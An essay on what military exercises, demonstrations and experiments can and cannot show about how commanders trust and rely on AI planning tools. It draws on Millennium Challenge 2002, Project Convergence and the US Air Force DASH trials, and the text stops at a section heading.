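# Military exercises, experiments and commanders' trust in AI in combat

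## Trust, reliance and what a test can show about combat

A military decision-support system (DSS) is software that gives a person information or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. Staffs use these systems to track units, sort intelligence reports and compare courses of action (COAs), the candidate plans they present to their commander. Some newer systems also draft COAs, using artificial intelligence. Armed forces try these tools out in exercises, demonstrations, simulators and surveys, and officers, officials and manufacturers often treat the results as evidence of how commanders will handle machine advice in war. The quality of that evidence depends on what the participants did, what the organisers recorded, and how closely the event resembled combat.

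In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a brigade staff spends three days in a command-post exercise. On the second morning, an AI planning tool proposes three courses of action for a river crossing. The staff picks the tool's top-ranked option, the commander approves it, and the crossing succeeds. On the last day, the officers rate their trust in the tool at 6 out of 7 on a questionnaire. What can researchers infer from this about the same staff three weeks into a war, when they are short of sleep and under shelling, and the tool's picture of the far bank is six hours old?

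As it stands, the exercise shows very little about combat. It showed that the tool ran, that the staff could operate it and that they liked it. Nobody gave the staff a bad plan, so the exercise did not test whether they would have turned one down.

### Attitude and behaviour

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice. To measure it, researchers need a record of behaviour, such as which plan the staff chose, whether anyone checked the route against the map, and how long the check took. A person can rely on a system without trusting it, or trust it without relying on it. An officer with forty minutes to issue an order may adopt a plan she distrusts because she has no time to write another. Her colleague may rate the tool highly and still rework every plan by hand because his commander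 insists on it. In the river-crossing case, the questionnaire measured trust. The choice of plan counts as reliance, but it was only one choice, and the advice happened to be good.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It can produce a commission error, which is acting on a wrong recommendation, or an omission error, which is failing to act because the system raised no alert. A watch officer who overlooks a column of vehicles on a drone feed because the software did not flag it has made an omission error. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject sound machine advice or to discount it more than the same advice from a person. Calibrated reliance lies between the two and means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Officers cannot be expected to do this perfectly, because anyone who could always tell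 good advice from bad would have little need for it.

Every recommendation that a staff receives and decides on falls into one of four cells.

| | Staff follows the advice | Staff rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Sound reliance | Needless rejection, and possibly algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Commission error, or deference to flawed advice | Error caught |

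The table excludes omission errors, because in those cases the system recommended nothing. The lower-left cell shows deference to flawed advice, which means acting on a wrong recommendation. That cell matters most for what a test can show about combat, but readers can't work it out from an exercise report that gives only an acceptance rate.

For example, suppose a tool makes 20 recommendations, 19 right and 1 wrong, and three staffs each work through all 20.

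| | Right, followed | Right, rejected | Wrong, followed | Wrong, rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff A | 19 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 95% |
| Staff B | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| Staff C | 19 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Staff A judged every plan correctly. Staff B rejected a good plan and acted on the bad one, but its acceptance rate is the same as A's. Staff C approved all the plans, possibly without reading them, and its rate is five percentage points higher than A's. If all 20 recommendations had been right, A and C would have had the same record.

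In general, let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *a* the rate at which a staff follows right advice, and *d* the rate at which it follows wrong advice. The acceptance rate is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*d*. If *p* is 0.95, replacing a staff that catches every error (*d* = 0) with one that catches none (*d* = 1) raises the acceptance rate by only 0.05. If *p* is 0.5, the same change raises it by 0.5. The quantity of interest is *d*, which can be measured only from cases where the advice is wrong.

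A test with only one bad plan also shows little about how often a staff defers to AI. A staff that acts on half of all bad plans will still reject a single one half the time. Even if a staff rejected ten bad plans out of ten, its true rate of acting on bad plans could be as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level and assuming the ten decisions were independent.

Researchers who want to measure deference therefore use seeded errors, known mistakes that they place in the advice to see whether users catch them. Seeding also helps because military plans seldom have an agreed right answer. Everyone can agree that a COA is wrong if it sends 60-tonne tanks over a bridge rated for 20 tonnes. If it leaves the left flank thinly held, two competent colonels may disagree, and a researcher who scores the staff's choice as an error is recording a difference of opinion. The timing of the error also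 matters. Staff are still wary of a new system on the first morning, but by the first failure, meaning the first error a user meets after a run of good advice, they may have stopped checking.

Even a commission error does not prove automation bias. The staff might have drawn up the same bad plan without the software, or accepted it from a respected major. Similarly, rejecting a sound plan from the software does not prove algorithm aversion, because the staff may reject sound plans from everybody. Showing that the software made the difference requires giving the same problem to comparable staffs who lack the tool, or who get the same plan from a human planner. Few military events include such a comparison, and most were not designed to.

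### Exercises, demonstrations and experiments

Armed forces use the word "experiment" loosely. A standard American attempt to sort out the uses is *Code of Best Practice Experimentation* (2002), by David Alberts and Richard Hayes, from the US Department of Defense's Command and Control Research Program (CCRP). It divides experiments into discovery, hypothesis testing and demonstration.

In a discovery experiment, the organisers introduce something new into a setting where they can watch people use it, to find out whether it might be useful and how. When satellite navigation was new, the US Marine Corps reportedly gave one battalion receivers and a few days to decide how to use them, then put the battalion through the standard exercise at Twentynine Palms in California. Alberts and Hayes caution that such events usually lack the control needed to infer cause and effect, and often include too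 few trials for statistics. They are also of little use unless observed closely. In one early event, the participants reorganised the way they worked halfway through. The organisers reported this as a major finding, but nobody had brought any means of recording the changes.

Records can also have smaller gaps. Numrich and Woods, in *Discovery Experimentation Campaign*, a tutorial from the Institute for Defense Analyses, describe simulator trials in which controllers on the ground steered weapons that aircraft had released from a distance. The participants were instructors with several combat deployments. Over 31 runs, the team collected 62 workload questionnaires, along with free-text surveys and debriefing notes. The objective data were less complete. One computer file recorded when a controller cleared a weapon to attack, but not which weapon. A similar gap would ruin a study of reliance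 on AI, because the log would show that the commander approved a plan at 10:42 but not whether it was the sound plan or the flawed one.

A hypothesis-testing experiment follows the usual scientific method. The experimenter varies one factor, holds the others as steady as possible, and observes the effect on the outcome. Alberts and Hayes cite work by the US defence research agency DARPA on whether different ways of presenting information changed individuals' situational awareness. An experimenter studying planning tools might give the same flawed plan to two groups of staffs, telling one group that software wrote it and the other that a human planner did. Such a test could distinguish automation bias from ordinary credulity.

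Demonstrations have the legitimate purpose of showing people what a system does, and the Code states that they "are not intended to generate new knowledge". Alberts and Hayes compare them to school chemistry, where pupils follow instructions and confirm what the textbook told them. The technology is well established, and the organisers arrange the scenario and participants so that it works. Problems arise when someone applies the result elsewhere. Alberts and Hayes report that the Department of Defense had more than once moved a capability built for one demonstration into a very different context, where it failed. In a demonstration of an AI planning tool, organisers have good reason to choose problems that the tool solves well. If they do, *p* is close to 1, and the acceptance rate gives almost no information about deference.

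Training exercises, which are meant to make a unit ready to fight, fall outside the Code's three types. In 2019 the US Army tried to combine an exercise with Japanese forces and an experiment in cyber and electronic warfare. Vogt, Huisingh and Zimmerman (2021) later compared the two kinds of event in *The Exercise-Experiment (E-E)*, describing the "success philosophy" of experiments as "safe to fail" and that of exercises as "must not fail". Most training exercises, they write, follow a sequence of events that ends in victory for the US or its coalition. If a unit does something unexpected, the controllers steer it back so that it still meets its training objectives. The experiment's controllers also had to intervene in the 2019 event. The experimenters had 17 objectives, and when the soldiers did not take the expected actions, the controllers had to prompt them again.

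Letting controllers intervene to keep an exercise going makes sense for training, because a battalion that is ambushed in the first hour and sits out the remaining two days learns only one lesson. But it also removes the consequences that would expose a bad plan. If the brigade had accepted a poor river crossing, a controller could have moved the enemy and restored the lost companies so the exercise could continue, and the staff might have trusted the tool as much as before.

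An exercise is success-oriented when its planners arrange it so that the system or concept being demonstrated will probably appear to work. In free play, by contrast, the rules allow the opposing side to choose its own actions and possibly win. This distinction was central to the dispute over Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US exercise whose controllers restricted the opposing force after its early successes.

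Analysts have long complained that people confuse experiments with exercises. Numrich and Woods quote Philip Morse and George Kimball, two founders of operations research, who warned in 1946 that experiments with military operations were useless if the forces treated them as ordinary tactical exercises. McCue, who had spent four years as an analyst at the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, writes in *The Art of Military Experimentation* (2004) that the key to the practice is that "an experiment is not an exercise". He lists the emphasis on winning among the reasons why military experimentation is so hard. Even so, Numrich and Woods observe that demonstrations often take place during training exercises, by which time the decisions about the system "are already done". The river-crossing case was a demonstration inside an exercise, so its high trust score came out of two activities, neither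 of which was designed to find fault with the tool.

### Four requirements for a valid experiment

The great advantage of an exercise over a laboratory is that the people in it are a real staff doing something like their real job. How much this matters depends on two kinds of validity. Internal validity is the degree to which a test shows that the factor under study, and nothing else, produced the result. External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for people, tasks and conditions other than those tested.

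In *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (2008) and his book *The Logic of Warfighting Experiments*, Richard Kass sets out four requirements for an experiment: the ability to use the new capability, to detect change, to isolate the reason for it, and to relate the results to actual operations. His example is a two-day exercise in which a unit looks for targets with its existing sensors on the first day and with new sensors on the second. The experimenters compare the percentage of targets found each day.

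The new sensors have to work, and the operators have to know how to use them. Kass calls it almost a truism that the principal lesson of most experiments is that the new capability was not ready. A briefing by the US Army Test and Evaluation Command describes this threat to validity as "Asset did not work or was not used". The threat is easy to miss with a planning tool. If the network drops and the staff goes back to the whiteboard, the low acceptance rate looks like algorithm aversion even though the network failure caused it.

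Next, a difference between the two days has to be distinguishable from noise. If visibility, targets and time of day all vary, the number of detections will vary too, regardless of the sensors. Experimenters reduce the noise by calibrating their instruments, limiting targets to one or two variations, and adding observations. Staff performance varies more than sensor performance. Differences in skill between two brigades' operations officers may affect the results more than any software could, so comparing one staff with the tool to another without it will mostly compare the officers.

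An experiment must also isolate the cause of any change. If detections rise on day two, the operators might have done better even with the old sensors, because they had a day's practice on the same kind of target. Kass recommends the usual remedies of experimental science, which are control groups, random assignment, and varying the order in which people meet the conditions. If a staff accepts more AI plans on the third day than on the first, the increase could mean that it has grown complacent, or that it has learned the terrain and can see at a glance that the plans are good.

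Last, the result has to apply to real operations, which requires operational units, realistic scenarios and an enemy who reacts. Kass presents the requirements as a logical sequence, and the order matters in the river-crossing case. A real staff used the tool, but the organisers had nothing to compare it with, so they could not detect a change or isolate its cause. However realistic the setting was, the exercise produced no finding about deference that could be applied to combat.

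Kass also makes clear that no single experiment can fully satisfy all four requirements. Control helps an experimenter detect a change and isolate its cause, but it tends to make the event less like war. Free play does the reverse. An experiment might give ten staffs the same flawed plan at noon on the second day. For a clean comparison, all ten must face the same situation at noon, so the researchers have to script the enemy's moves and the incoming reports up to that point, and probably correct any staff that strays. If the enemy can act freely instead, the staffs will be fighting ten different battles by noon. In one, the plan may call for a bridge that the enemy has already destroyed, which makes the flaw easy to notice. In another, the enemy may have left the sector, so the bad plan would succeed. The experiment is then more like war, but the researchers can no longer say what the ten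 decisions have in common.

The methods that Kass compares show the same tension. A constructive simulation, in which software fights both sides without human intervention, can be rerun many times under identical conditions, but it has no commander whose reliance researchers could measure. Pairing a real staff with simulated forces restores human judgement but adds variability, and people often play differently against a computer than against a live opponent. Screen-based studies of individuals, such as the one with cadets at West Point, are among the more controlled methods. Field experiments come closest to real operations, but Kass notes that they seldom include multiple trials.

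Some experimental controls don't make an exercise less realistic. A researcher can toss a coin to decide which of two battalions gets the flawed plan, and log which plan the commander approves, without making the battle feel less real to either battalion. When control and realism do conflict, Kass advises giving priority to internal validity if one expects a small effect, and to external validity if one expects a large effect and wants to know whether it appears with typical units in the field. A tendency that appears only when the advice is wrong, perhaps once in twenty recommendations, will be hard to detect amid the other variation in a field exercise, even if it is strong. That is a reason to run controlled tests with many seeded errors first and realistic tests afterwards. This order fits Kass's own solution, a campaign of several experiments in which each supplies some of the validity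 that the others lack.

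## Scripted exercises and demonstrations

Millennium Challenge 2002 came at the end of a campaign of the kind Kass recommends. US Joint Forces Command, then responsible for experiments across the armed services, had spent more than two years building up to it through smaller events, according to the command's final report, now on the Hoover Institution's wargaming site. Congress had ordered the experiment and wanted it to include both live and simulated troops. It ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002, according to the Pentagon briefing *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), and cost $250 million, according to Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2002). *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* (Garamone, 2002) reported that General William Kernan, who led the command, announced shortly before the experiment began that 13,500 people would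 take part at nine live-force sites and 17 simulation sites.

The event is relevant to machine advice because its main subject, Rapid Decisive Operations, included an early relative of today's decision-support systems. This component, operational net assessment, used systems analysis, modelling and simulation to find an enemy's critical points and predict the effects of striking them. If the experiment had gone as announced, it might have shown how a real staff handled such predictions against an enemy who was trying to make them wrong.

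### Millennium Challenge 2002

At a press conference on 18 July, Kernan had promised that sort of enemy, describing the event as free play and saying of the opposing force, "The OPFOR has the ability to win here." The remark appears in *Playing War* (Kendall, 2022), a dissertation based partly on interviews with the organisers and with Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine lieutenant general who commanded the opposing side, Red, against the American side, Blue.

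Van Riper came to Millennium Challenge with a grievance. In a smaller experiment the year before, he had objected that Blue's success depended on unproven technology, and the organisers had assured him that they were developing the concepts, not validating them. He told Kendall that the command then informed Congress that the experiment had validated one of the concepts. Although he was not a neutral witness, his report of 12 August 2002, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, was careful. It grades each restriction on Red by how much it would distort the assessment, and rates several as minor.

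Early on 27 July, Red watched a second group of Blue amphibious ships pass through the straits into the Gulf. Van Riper had concluded from Blue's ultimatums that Blue meant to attack whatever he did, so he struck first, with aircraft, ships and missiles together. His forces avoided using radio, and airfield towers signalled aircraft with flashing lights. By Kendall's account, the strike sank most of the Blue fleet. The National Security Archive (2024), summarising a *Washington Post* article on the declassified report, says the defeat took ten minutes.

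A retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare assessed the simulated hits, and his list of destroyed ships included major warships and four amphibious ships. The controllers then ruled that Blue had lost four ships in all, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper, they reached that figure by asking how many ships Blue needed to continue.

Further restrictions followed. The main ones in his report, with the reasons he records, were these.

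| Date | What the controllers did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Barred Red from starting significant attacks between 21:00 and 09:00 | Too few staff for round-the-clock play |
| 29 July | Sent orders to Red's forces over Van Riper's head | Blue had not "set conditions" for its landings, and the simulation had to match live events |
| 29 July and 1 August | Refused Red's requests to use chemical weapons | Out of character for the fictional Red general; later, the secrecy level of Blue's response |
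| 5 August | Had Red's troops surrender two of four disputed islands | Blue could not muster enough force against all four |
| 5 to 9 August | Supplied the Red general's location daily until his planned death | Blue could not find him |

The controllers' messages of 29 July show how closely they managed the fighting. One listed Red air-defence batteries that were to switch on their radars and absorb the expected Blue strikes. If that did not clear a corridor, the controllers would turn off the surviving batteries themselves during the night. Afterwards the commander of Blue's air component, Lieutenant General William Hobbins, said that stealth aircraft had managed to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*. The aircraft may have done so, but the controllers were also helping to clear the corridor, so the result can't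 be credited to the aircraft alone.

The episode that matters most for trust came at a review on 1 August, when the Blue commander cited a planned special-operations raid as a sign that the net assessment worked. According to Van Riper, a cell within the control group had passed the information behind the raid directly to Blue's staff. It had not come from the assessment database, and people later worked backwards to connect the raid with the database. An officer at the review had good reason to leave with more confidence in the database because of a success it had not produced.

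Van Riper gave up command of Red partway through and stayed on as an adviser. In his report he concluded that the result had been settled by 31 July, and that Joint Forces Command could honestly present the event only as a training exercise. The command did not release the report. The Pentagon declassified part of it eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive asked for it.

### The organisers' defence

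The organisers had a better case than the word "rigged" suggests. That label stuck to the event after the *Army Times* used it that August. The organisers told Kendall that the opening strike had partly exploited a fault in the simulation. Technicians had joined more than 40 separate computer models, and when the shooting began, Blue's ships appeared with their self-defence systems switched off, in a place where no admiral would have put a carrier group.

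According to Van Riper's report, analysts found another fault after the strike, which had prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from Red's aircraft. The naval expert then removed every air-launched hit from his count. This saved only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, so that fault explains very little of the defeat. The correction does not show how Blue would have fared with its ships properly placed and defended, and no rerun of the battle tested this.

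Live forces were the other constraint. Paratroopers at Fort Bragg, troops at Fort Irwin and ships off San Diego could act only during fixed windows. The Army had to finish trials of its new Stryker vehicle in time for a report to Congress. The Marine Corps had put $50 million into the event for training, and Major General Dean Cash, who directed experimentation at the command, expected most of the effort to go to training. If the sunken fleet had not been restored, thousands of people would have had nothing to do. That October, a columnist for the U.S. Naval Institute wrote that the game would have stopped at once without the reversal.

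Cash also regarded the opposing force as a variable that he could insert or remove as the experiment required. While Van Riper had planned to win a contest, Cash wanted to watch a headquarters use new planning methods, so he needed the headquarters to survive. That is a respectable way to run an experiment, but it isn't the free play that Kernan had publicly promised.

All this explains why the controllers intervened, but the later Blue victories are still not evidence that the concepts would work against an enemy free to resist them. The command acknowledged in its final report that the limits on the opposing force had grown until the end state was scripted. Senior officers were more confident in public. Nextgov's *Millennium Challenge IDs systems* (2002) reported that General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the money had been "well spent", and that Kernan named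 concepts and systems that deserved "immediate investment". The trade magazine SIGNAL wrote that the experiment had "tested and validated" new concepts. The command did not endorse everything, however. Kendall found that the event persuaded senior leaders of the value of a standing headquarters for joint operations, but built no consensus around Rapid Decisive Operations or the net assessment.

The controllers restricted Blue too, a detail in his interviews that has had much less attention than the sunken fleet. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, the Blue commander, had received the mission only four months earlier, and he and his staff tended to fall back on the massed force they knew. The controllers limited his access to forces, and senior mentors steered him towards the new methods. The organisers offer this as proof that they were even-handed, and it is a fair reply to the charge that they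 favoured one side. But Bell's staff used the new methods after the controllers had taken away the alternative, so the exercise cannot show whether they would have relied on those methods by choice.

### Project Convergence

In August and September 2020 the US Army held the first Project Convergence at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, to connect sensors, software and weapons that it had not designed to work together. Jen Judson and Nathan Strout described it for C4ISRNET. On the last day the Army flew in reporters, who joined military leaders, foreign officers, engineers and legislative staff in a small warehouse. Ten operators sat at monitors at the front. A program called FIRESTORM recommended which weapon should engage each target. The audience could see its recommendations appear on a large screen for the operators to review and approve. Army leaders said the time from detecting a target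 to firing on it had fallen from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

Senior leaders were delighted, and the Secretary of Defense promised larger versions with other services and countries. This worried Thomas Spoehr, a retired Army lieutenant general at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In *Project Convergence*, a commentary published in Breaking Defense that November, he praised the event but warned that as an experiment attracts more money, participants and publicity, its organisers have more reason to avoid embarrassment. He argued that they begin to decide results in advance, and the experiment becomes a demonstration used to win budgets and good press. He advised the Army to admit only participants and systems that helped answer specified questions.

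Spoehr supports this with the general record of military experimentation and the testimony of a former head of Joint Forces Command, but he doesn't count how many experiments have gone this way. He worries about the size of an event and the attention it gets, but an event can grow in both and also become harder. For the following year, the Army planned to bring in live troops as an enemy and to jam its own networks, and both would give the software more chances to go wrong.

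The Army could point to its openness, since it missed two targets in front of the reporters. One drone was meant to guide a bomb dropped by another, but the network connection failed. A shell from a prototype long-range cannon landed accurately but did not explode. General Mike Murray, head of Army Futures Command, confirmed the lost connection and told C4ISRNET, "It's OK to fail", adding that engineers had been constantly rewriting code and fixing things. Spoehr himself commended this attitude.

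The Army's candour about the two misses at Yuma counts against the charge that the event was a mere show, but it is not evidence that the Army learned anything about its operators' judgement. Both misses were equipment failures, a dropped connection and a dud shell, and neither gave an operator a bad recommendation to accept or refuse. Judson and Strout quote officials who conceded that the AI remained brittle, but they report no count of wrong recommendations and no case in which an operator rejected one.

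The headline measure was speed, which penalises operators for checking recommendations. If comparing a recommendation with the map takes 30 seconds, the check adds 2.5 per cent to a process that lasts 20 minutes, but 150 per cent to one that lasts 20 seconds. Operators can therefore improve the figure shown to visitors by approving recommendations at a glance, whether or not they are sound. When organisers report only speed, careless reliance looks the same as well-founded reliance, and careful checking looks like a fault.

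### Pressures to succeed

McCue (2003) writes in *The Practice of Military Experimentation* that an event is an experiment rather than a demonstration only if it has more than one possible outcome and the organisers can tell the outcomes apart. In his parable, a stranger arrives in a town that needs a doctor, and the townspeople tell him to prove himself by taking out a dog's appendix. He does it and they hire him. Years later another stranger offers, unprompted, to perform the same operation, and they run him out of town. The townspeople had chosen the first man's operation as a sample of what a doctor can do, but the second man chose his own, and it may have been the only one he knew. The same doubt applies when a company brings its planning software to an exercise along with the scenario it will solve.

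Fear of failure is one reason why organisers prefer the known operation. McCue observes that people in military work, especially those in uniform, tolerate failure badly in themselves and in others, and that experimenters seem to need occasional reassurance that failure is acceptable. He also warns that this reassurance can go too far. Experimenters learn something from an idea that fails, but that doesn't excuse a team that failed to reserve the range or collect its data. Failures are also difficult to report, because a commander signs whatever leaves the headquarters, and military readers tend to take an account of difficulties as excuse-making or as an attack on somebody else. Bad results may therefore never be written down, or never leave the building. None of the people Kendall interviewed about Millennium Challenge remembered seeing Van Riper's report, although he had handed copies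 to the generals at the final review.

*Innovation through Discovery Experimentation* (Numrich, Woods and colleagues, 2017) describes the practical pressure of holding a demonstration inside someone else's training exercise. The unit is there to train, and little can interfere with its timetable. If the training runs late, the organisers may cancel the demonstration and never find it another slot. Having paid for one chance, the developers come to feel that the demonstration "cannot afford to fail". They usually have no baseline to compare it with and no plan to repeat it. Kevin Woods, a former concept developer at Joint Forces Command, and his colleagues want a series of cheaper trials first, in which an idea has every opportunity to fail early, because a fatal weakness does less harm in a war game than in a war. Even a good performance in the field guarantees little. American tank-destroyer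 battalions did very well in the Louisiana manoeuvres, held before the United States entered the Second World War, but the Army later abandoned them.

People on the ground also help an event go well without anyone telling them to. During the final experiment in the Marine Corps' Urban Warrior series, the observers attached to the Blue units walked ahead of them to find the tripwires. McCue compares this, only half-jokingly, to hostages bonding with their captors. In an earlier experiment in the series, an officer reported that rockets and guns fired from helicopters had been remarkably effective in a city. They were effective in the experiment because the rules for judging their fire made no provision for misses.

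After such events, organisers often ask participants what they thought of the equipment. McCue calls this a shortcut and gives cases where it made equipment seem better or worse than it was. Marines said they liked an experimental gun sight but scored lower with it than with the ordinary one. American bomber gunners in the Second World War liked tracer ammunition despite considerable evidence that it made their shooting worse. Submarine captains in the Pacific disliked their new air-search radar because they seemed to meet more aircraft when it was on, and they suspected that the Japanese were homing in on it. Analysts found that the number of aircraft near the submarines had not risen; the radar was detecting planes that the lookouts would have missed.

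Trust is an attitude, and asking people is the obvious way to measure it. But participants may feel that they are supposed to like the equipment, and after using it briefly in artificial conditions, they may not know whether they do. Even a sincere answer would describe the system as the event presented it.

### What a script does to evidence on trust

A script most directly affects the advice that users see. A planning tool might give sound plans for 80 out of 100 problems. Before a demonstration, the developers rehearse all 100, find 18 of the 20 bad plans, and drop those problems without saying so. That leaves 82 problems, two of which still produce bad plans. A staff that works through 20 of the 82, picked at random, will see about 0.5 bad plans on average and has a 57 per cent chance of seeing none. Without the rehearsal, it would have seen four on average, and the chance of seeing none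 would have been under 1 per cent.

The staff in this example will come away with a very inaccurate view of the tool and no practice in catching its mistakes, even though nobody lied to them. The developers prepared as any competent team would for an audience, and the tool itself produced every plan the staff saw.

Scripts also change the consequences of rejecting a recommendation. Suppose the software recommends a landing zone at 08:40 for a live parachute drop at 09:00, and the operations officer dislikes it. If she rejects it, the aircraft may lose their slot in the airspace, several hundred people will have travelled for nothing, and a visiting general will ask why. If she accepts it and it is a poor choice, the paratroopers land on a training range and walk to the assembly point. In war, she would have to weigh the harm from delay against the harm from a bad landing zone. The exercise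 removes most of the second harm but still gives her reasons to avoid delay, so her acceptance may reflect only a wish not to disrupt the event.

An officer may also misunderstand what the organisers want. McCue found that participants who had done something puzzling would explain at the debriefing that they thought the experimenters wanted them to. If an event is named after the software, few officers would assume that the organisers wanted them to ignore it.

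Fixing failures during an event also removes evidence about trust. At Yuma, engineers kept rewriting code, which was the right thing to do with immature technology. But when an engineer corrects a faulty recommendation overnight, the operator never has to decide whether to believe it and may never hear about it. The event then leaves no record of how operators react to a first failure, or of the hours afterwards, when some people stop using a system altogether and others explain the error away.

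A restart has the same effect on a larger scale. McCue accepts that organisers may have to begin again when the experimental side suffers an early defeat, but he sees two dangers. The opposing force may stop trying because it expects to repeat the battle until it loses, and everyone may remember only the victory, as if the defeat had not happened. His remedy is to report the first run as more valid than the second, because the first resulted from free play and the second from the controllers' intervention. By that standard, refloating the Blue fleet was defensible, but it was a mistake to base conclusions on the victories that followed.

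These distortions mostly raise acceptance and trust, but a flimsy prototype can lead users to reject the idea behind it. McCue records Marines who rejected devices for their batteries or lack of ruggedness, not realising that these were stand-ins for equipment that did not yet exist. Stand-ins can also make a technology look better than it is. In one experiment, people with radios played the part of remote sensors and never raised a false alarm, so the trial could show only that a large number of perfect sensors is useful. A demonstration of an AI tool has the same defect if an engineer quietly tidies the output. Because the errors can raise or lower trust, and their size depends on who rehearsed what, an analyst can't correct a showcase's trust score by subtracting a standard amount.

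### What scripts are good for

Exercises with live forces still need scripts for safety. Aircraft, artillery and paratroopers can't share a range unless everyone knows where the others will be, and a commander who improvises with real ammunition may kill someone.

Scripted events are also a sensible way to find out whether the parts connect. Much of what the Army learned at Yuma was about such connections. It linked ground and air systems through a network of small drones for the first time, and found that the link was hard to maintain and that crosswinds grounded the drones on many days. In some cases it passed data directly between machines where it had expected operators to retype it. The engineers needed to send a known message at a known time to a known receiver, and to repeat this as often as necessary. An enemy acting freely would have made the faults harder to trace. This work has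 to come first because a staff must receive a recommendation before it can misuse it or wisely reject it.

Training is also a benefit, and a unit that lends its soldiers to an experiment can reasonably ask for some. McCue advises the unit and the experimenters to agree on the training well in advance, so that the experimenters can see how any change would affect their main question. He thinks training and experimentation often conflict less than people suppose. After several experiments, Marines told him that they had never had better training. He attributed this partly to the absence of the usual artificial rules, such as the rule that leaders cannot be killed.

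He also recommends telling participants in advance which actions the script requires and which decisions are their own. This would be easy to arrange for a decision aid. The organisers of a parachute drop can fix the hour, the aircraft and the safety limits, clear two landing zones, and tell the staff that the software will recommend one but they may use the other.

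## Trials of AI planning tools with military staffs

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software gave battle staffs a set of options to choose from. In the third trial, the Air Force rated 97% of the best program's plans as sound, compared with 48% of the plans that people wrote. These results strongly support using the software, but they provide much less information about what officers do when it is wrong.

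### Three sprints in Las Vegas

The 805th Combat Training Squadron, the Air Force's experimental unit for command and control, hosted the trials. Most of the participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets from a control post. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* reports that each trial isolated one decision, such as which weapon to use against a target. The battle managers first worked through a simulated scenario with the tools they had at their home stations, while software developers watched. The developers then spent two weeks writing programs to help with that decision and testing them with battle managers in repeated runs.

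The official results come from articles by Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) covers the first trial, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* the second, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* the third. The DASH-2 speeds in the table are those Major General Robert Claude gave to reporters, as published in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

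| | DASH-1, April 2025 | DASH-2, July 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software teams** | 4 from industry, 1 military | 6 from industry, 1 military | 6 from industry, 1 military |
| **Operators** | US, Canadian | US | US, Canadian, British |
| **Task** | Work out which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Choose the best weapon for a target | Build complete COAs |
| **Speed** | Average decision time fell seven-fold | Software: 10 COAs in about 8 seconds. Staff: 3 in about 16 minutes | Software: under a minute. Staff: about 19 minutes |
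| **Quality** | Software errors "on par with human error" | Software accuracy "on par with human performance" | Best tool 97% viable and valid, humans 48% |

Unlike most demonstrations, DASH-1 had a proper baseline, because the battle managers fought one scenario unaided and then similar ones with the software. But they always used the software second, so practice may have improved their later results, the effect Kass warned about. Practice is unlikely to explain a seven-fold gain in speed, but it could more easily explain part of a gain in quality.

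*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, a DefenseScoop article by a reporter who watched part of DASH-2, describes developers often sitting beside the battle managers during the 45-minute runs and taking their criticism. When a task came in, a program would rank the available weapons and often show the reasons for its ranking, which made the battle managers more confident.

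The published speeds for DASH-2 differ. Claude's figures imply that the software produced each COA 400 times faster than the staff did. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, put the gain at sixteen-fold. An airman who took part told DefenseScoop that the unaided process took about 10 minutes, not 16. The numbers may describe different programs or different parts of the task. It is unclear from the published accounts when the clock stopped, which matters for assessing reliance. If it stopped when a list of options appeared on the screen, the result leaves out the time a person spends reading the list.

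### Subtle errors

Henley said the DASH-2 software was about as accurate as humans. Claude was less positive, telling reporters that the courses of action it produced "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense understood him to mean that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a program that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

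Both accounts can be true. An AI tool can be "on par with humans" and still do badly, because the humans may have done badly too. Even at equal accuracy, whichever side produces more plans will produce more bad ones. At 70% validity, approximately one vendor's score in DASH-2, an AI tool's ten COAs would include three flawed ones on average, and a staff's three would include about one. Staff may also find their own errors more easily. An officer who planned a strike knows whether she considered the weather, but when she reviews a finished plan from an AI tool, the target, aircraft and weapon may all look sensible, and she has to notice that a consideration is missing.

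Claude blamed the inaccurate results in the trials on the short time for coding. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, then the squadron's commander, told DefenseScoop that another reason was that the Air Force had not supplied the programs with weather variables, which a human would consider automatically. If he is right about humans, the battle managers had a fair chance of catching such errors, and the trials unintentionally tested whether they would defer to the programs. The Air Force did not publish a count of the errors they caught.

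Other errors would have been harder for the battle managers to catch. The DASH-2 scenario included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber weapons. One battle manager, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, said that the software made him think of options outside the Air Force, but that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. Software that widens users' choices in this way is most useful in the areas where they are least able to check it.

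The number of plans also makes them hard to check. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody can read 300 strike plans in the three minutes available for each problem, so people depend on the program's ranking. The share of valid plans among the top few therefore matters more than the share among all 300, but the Air Force has released only overall figures.

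### The 97% score

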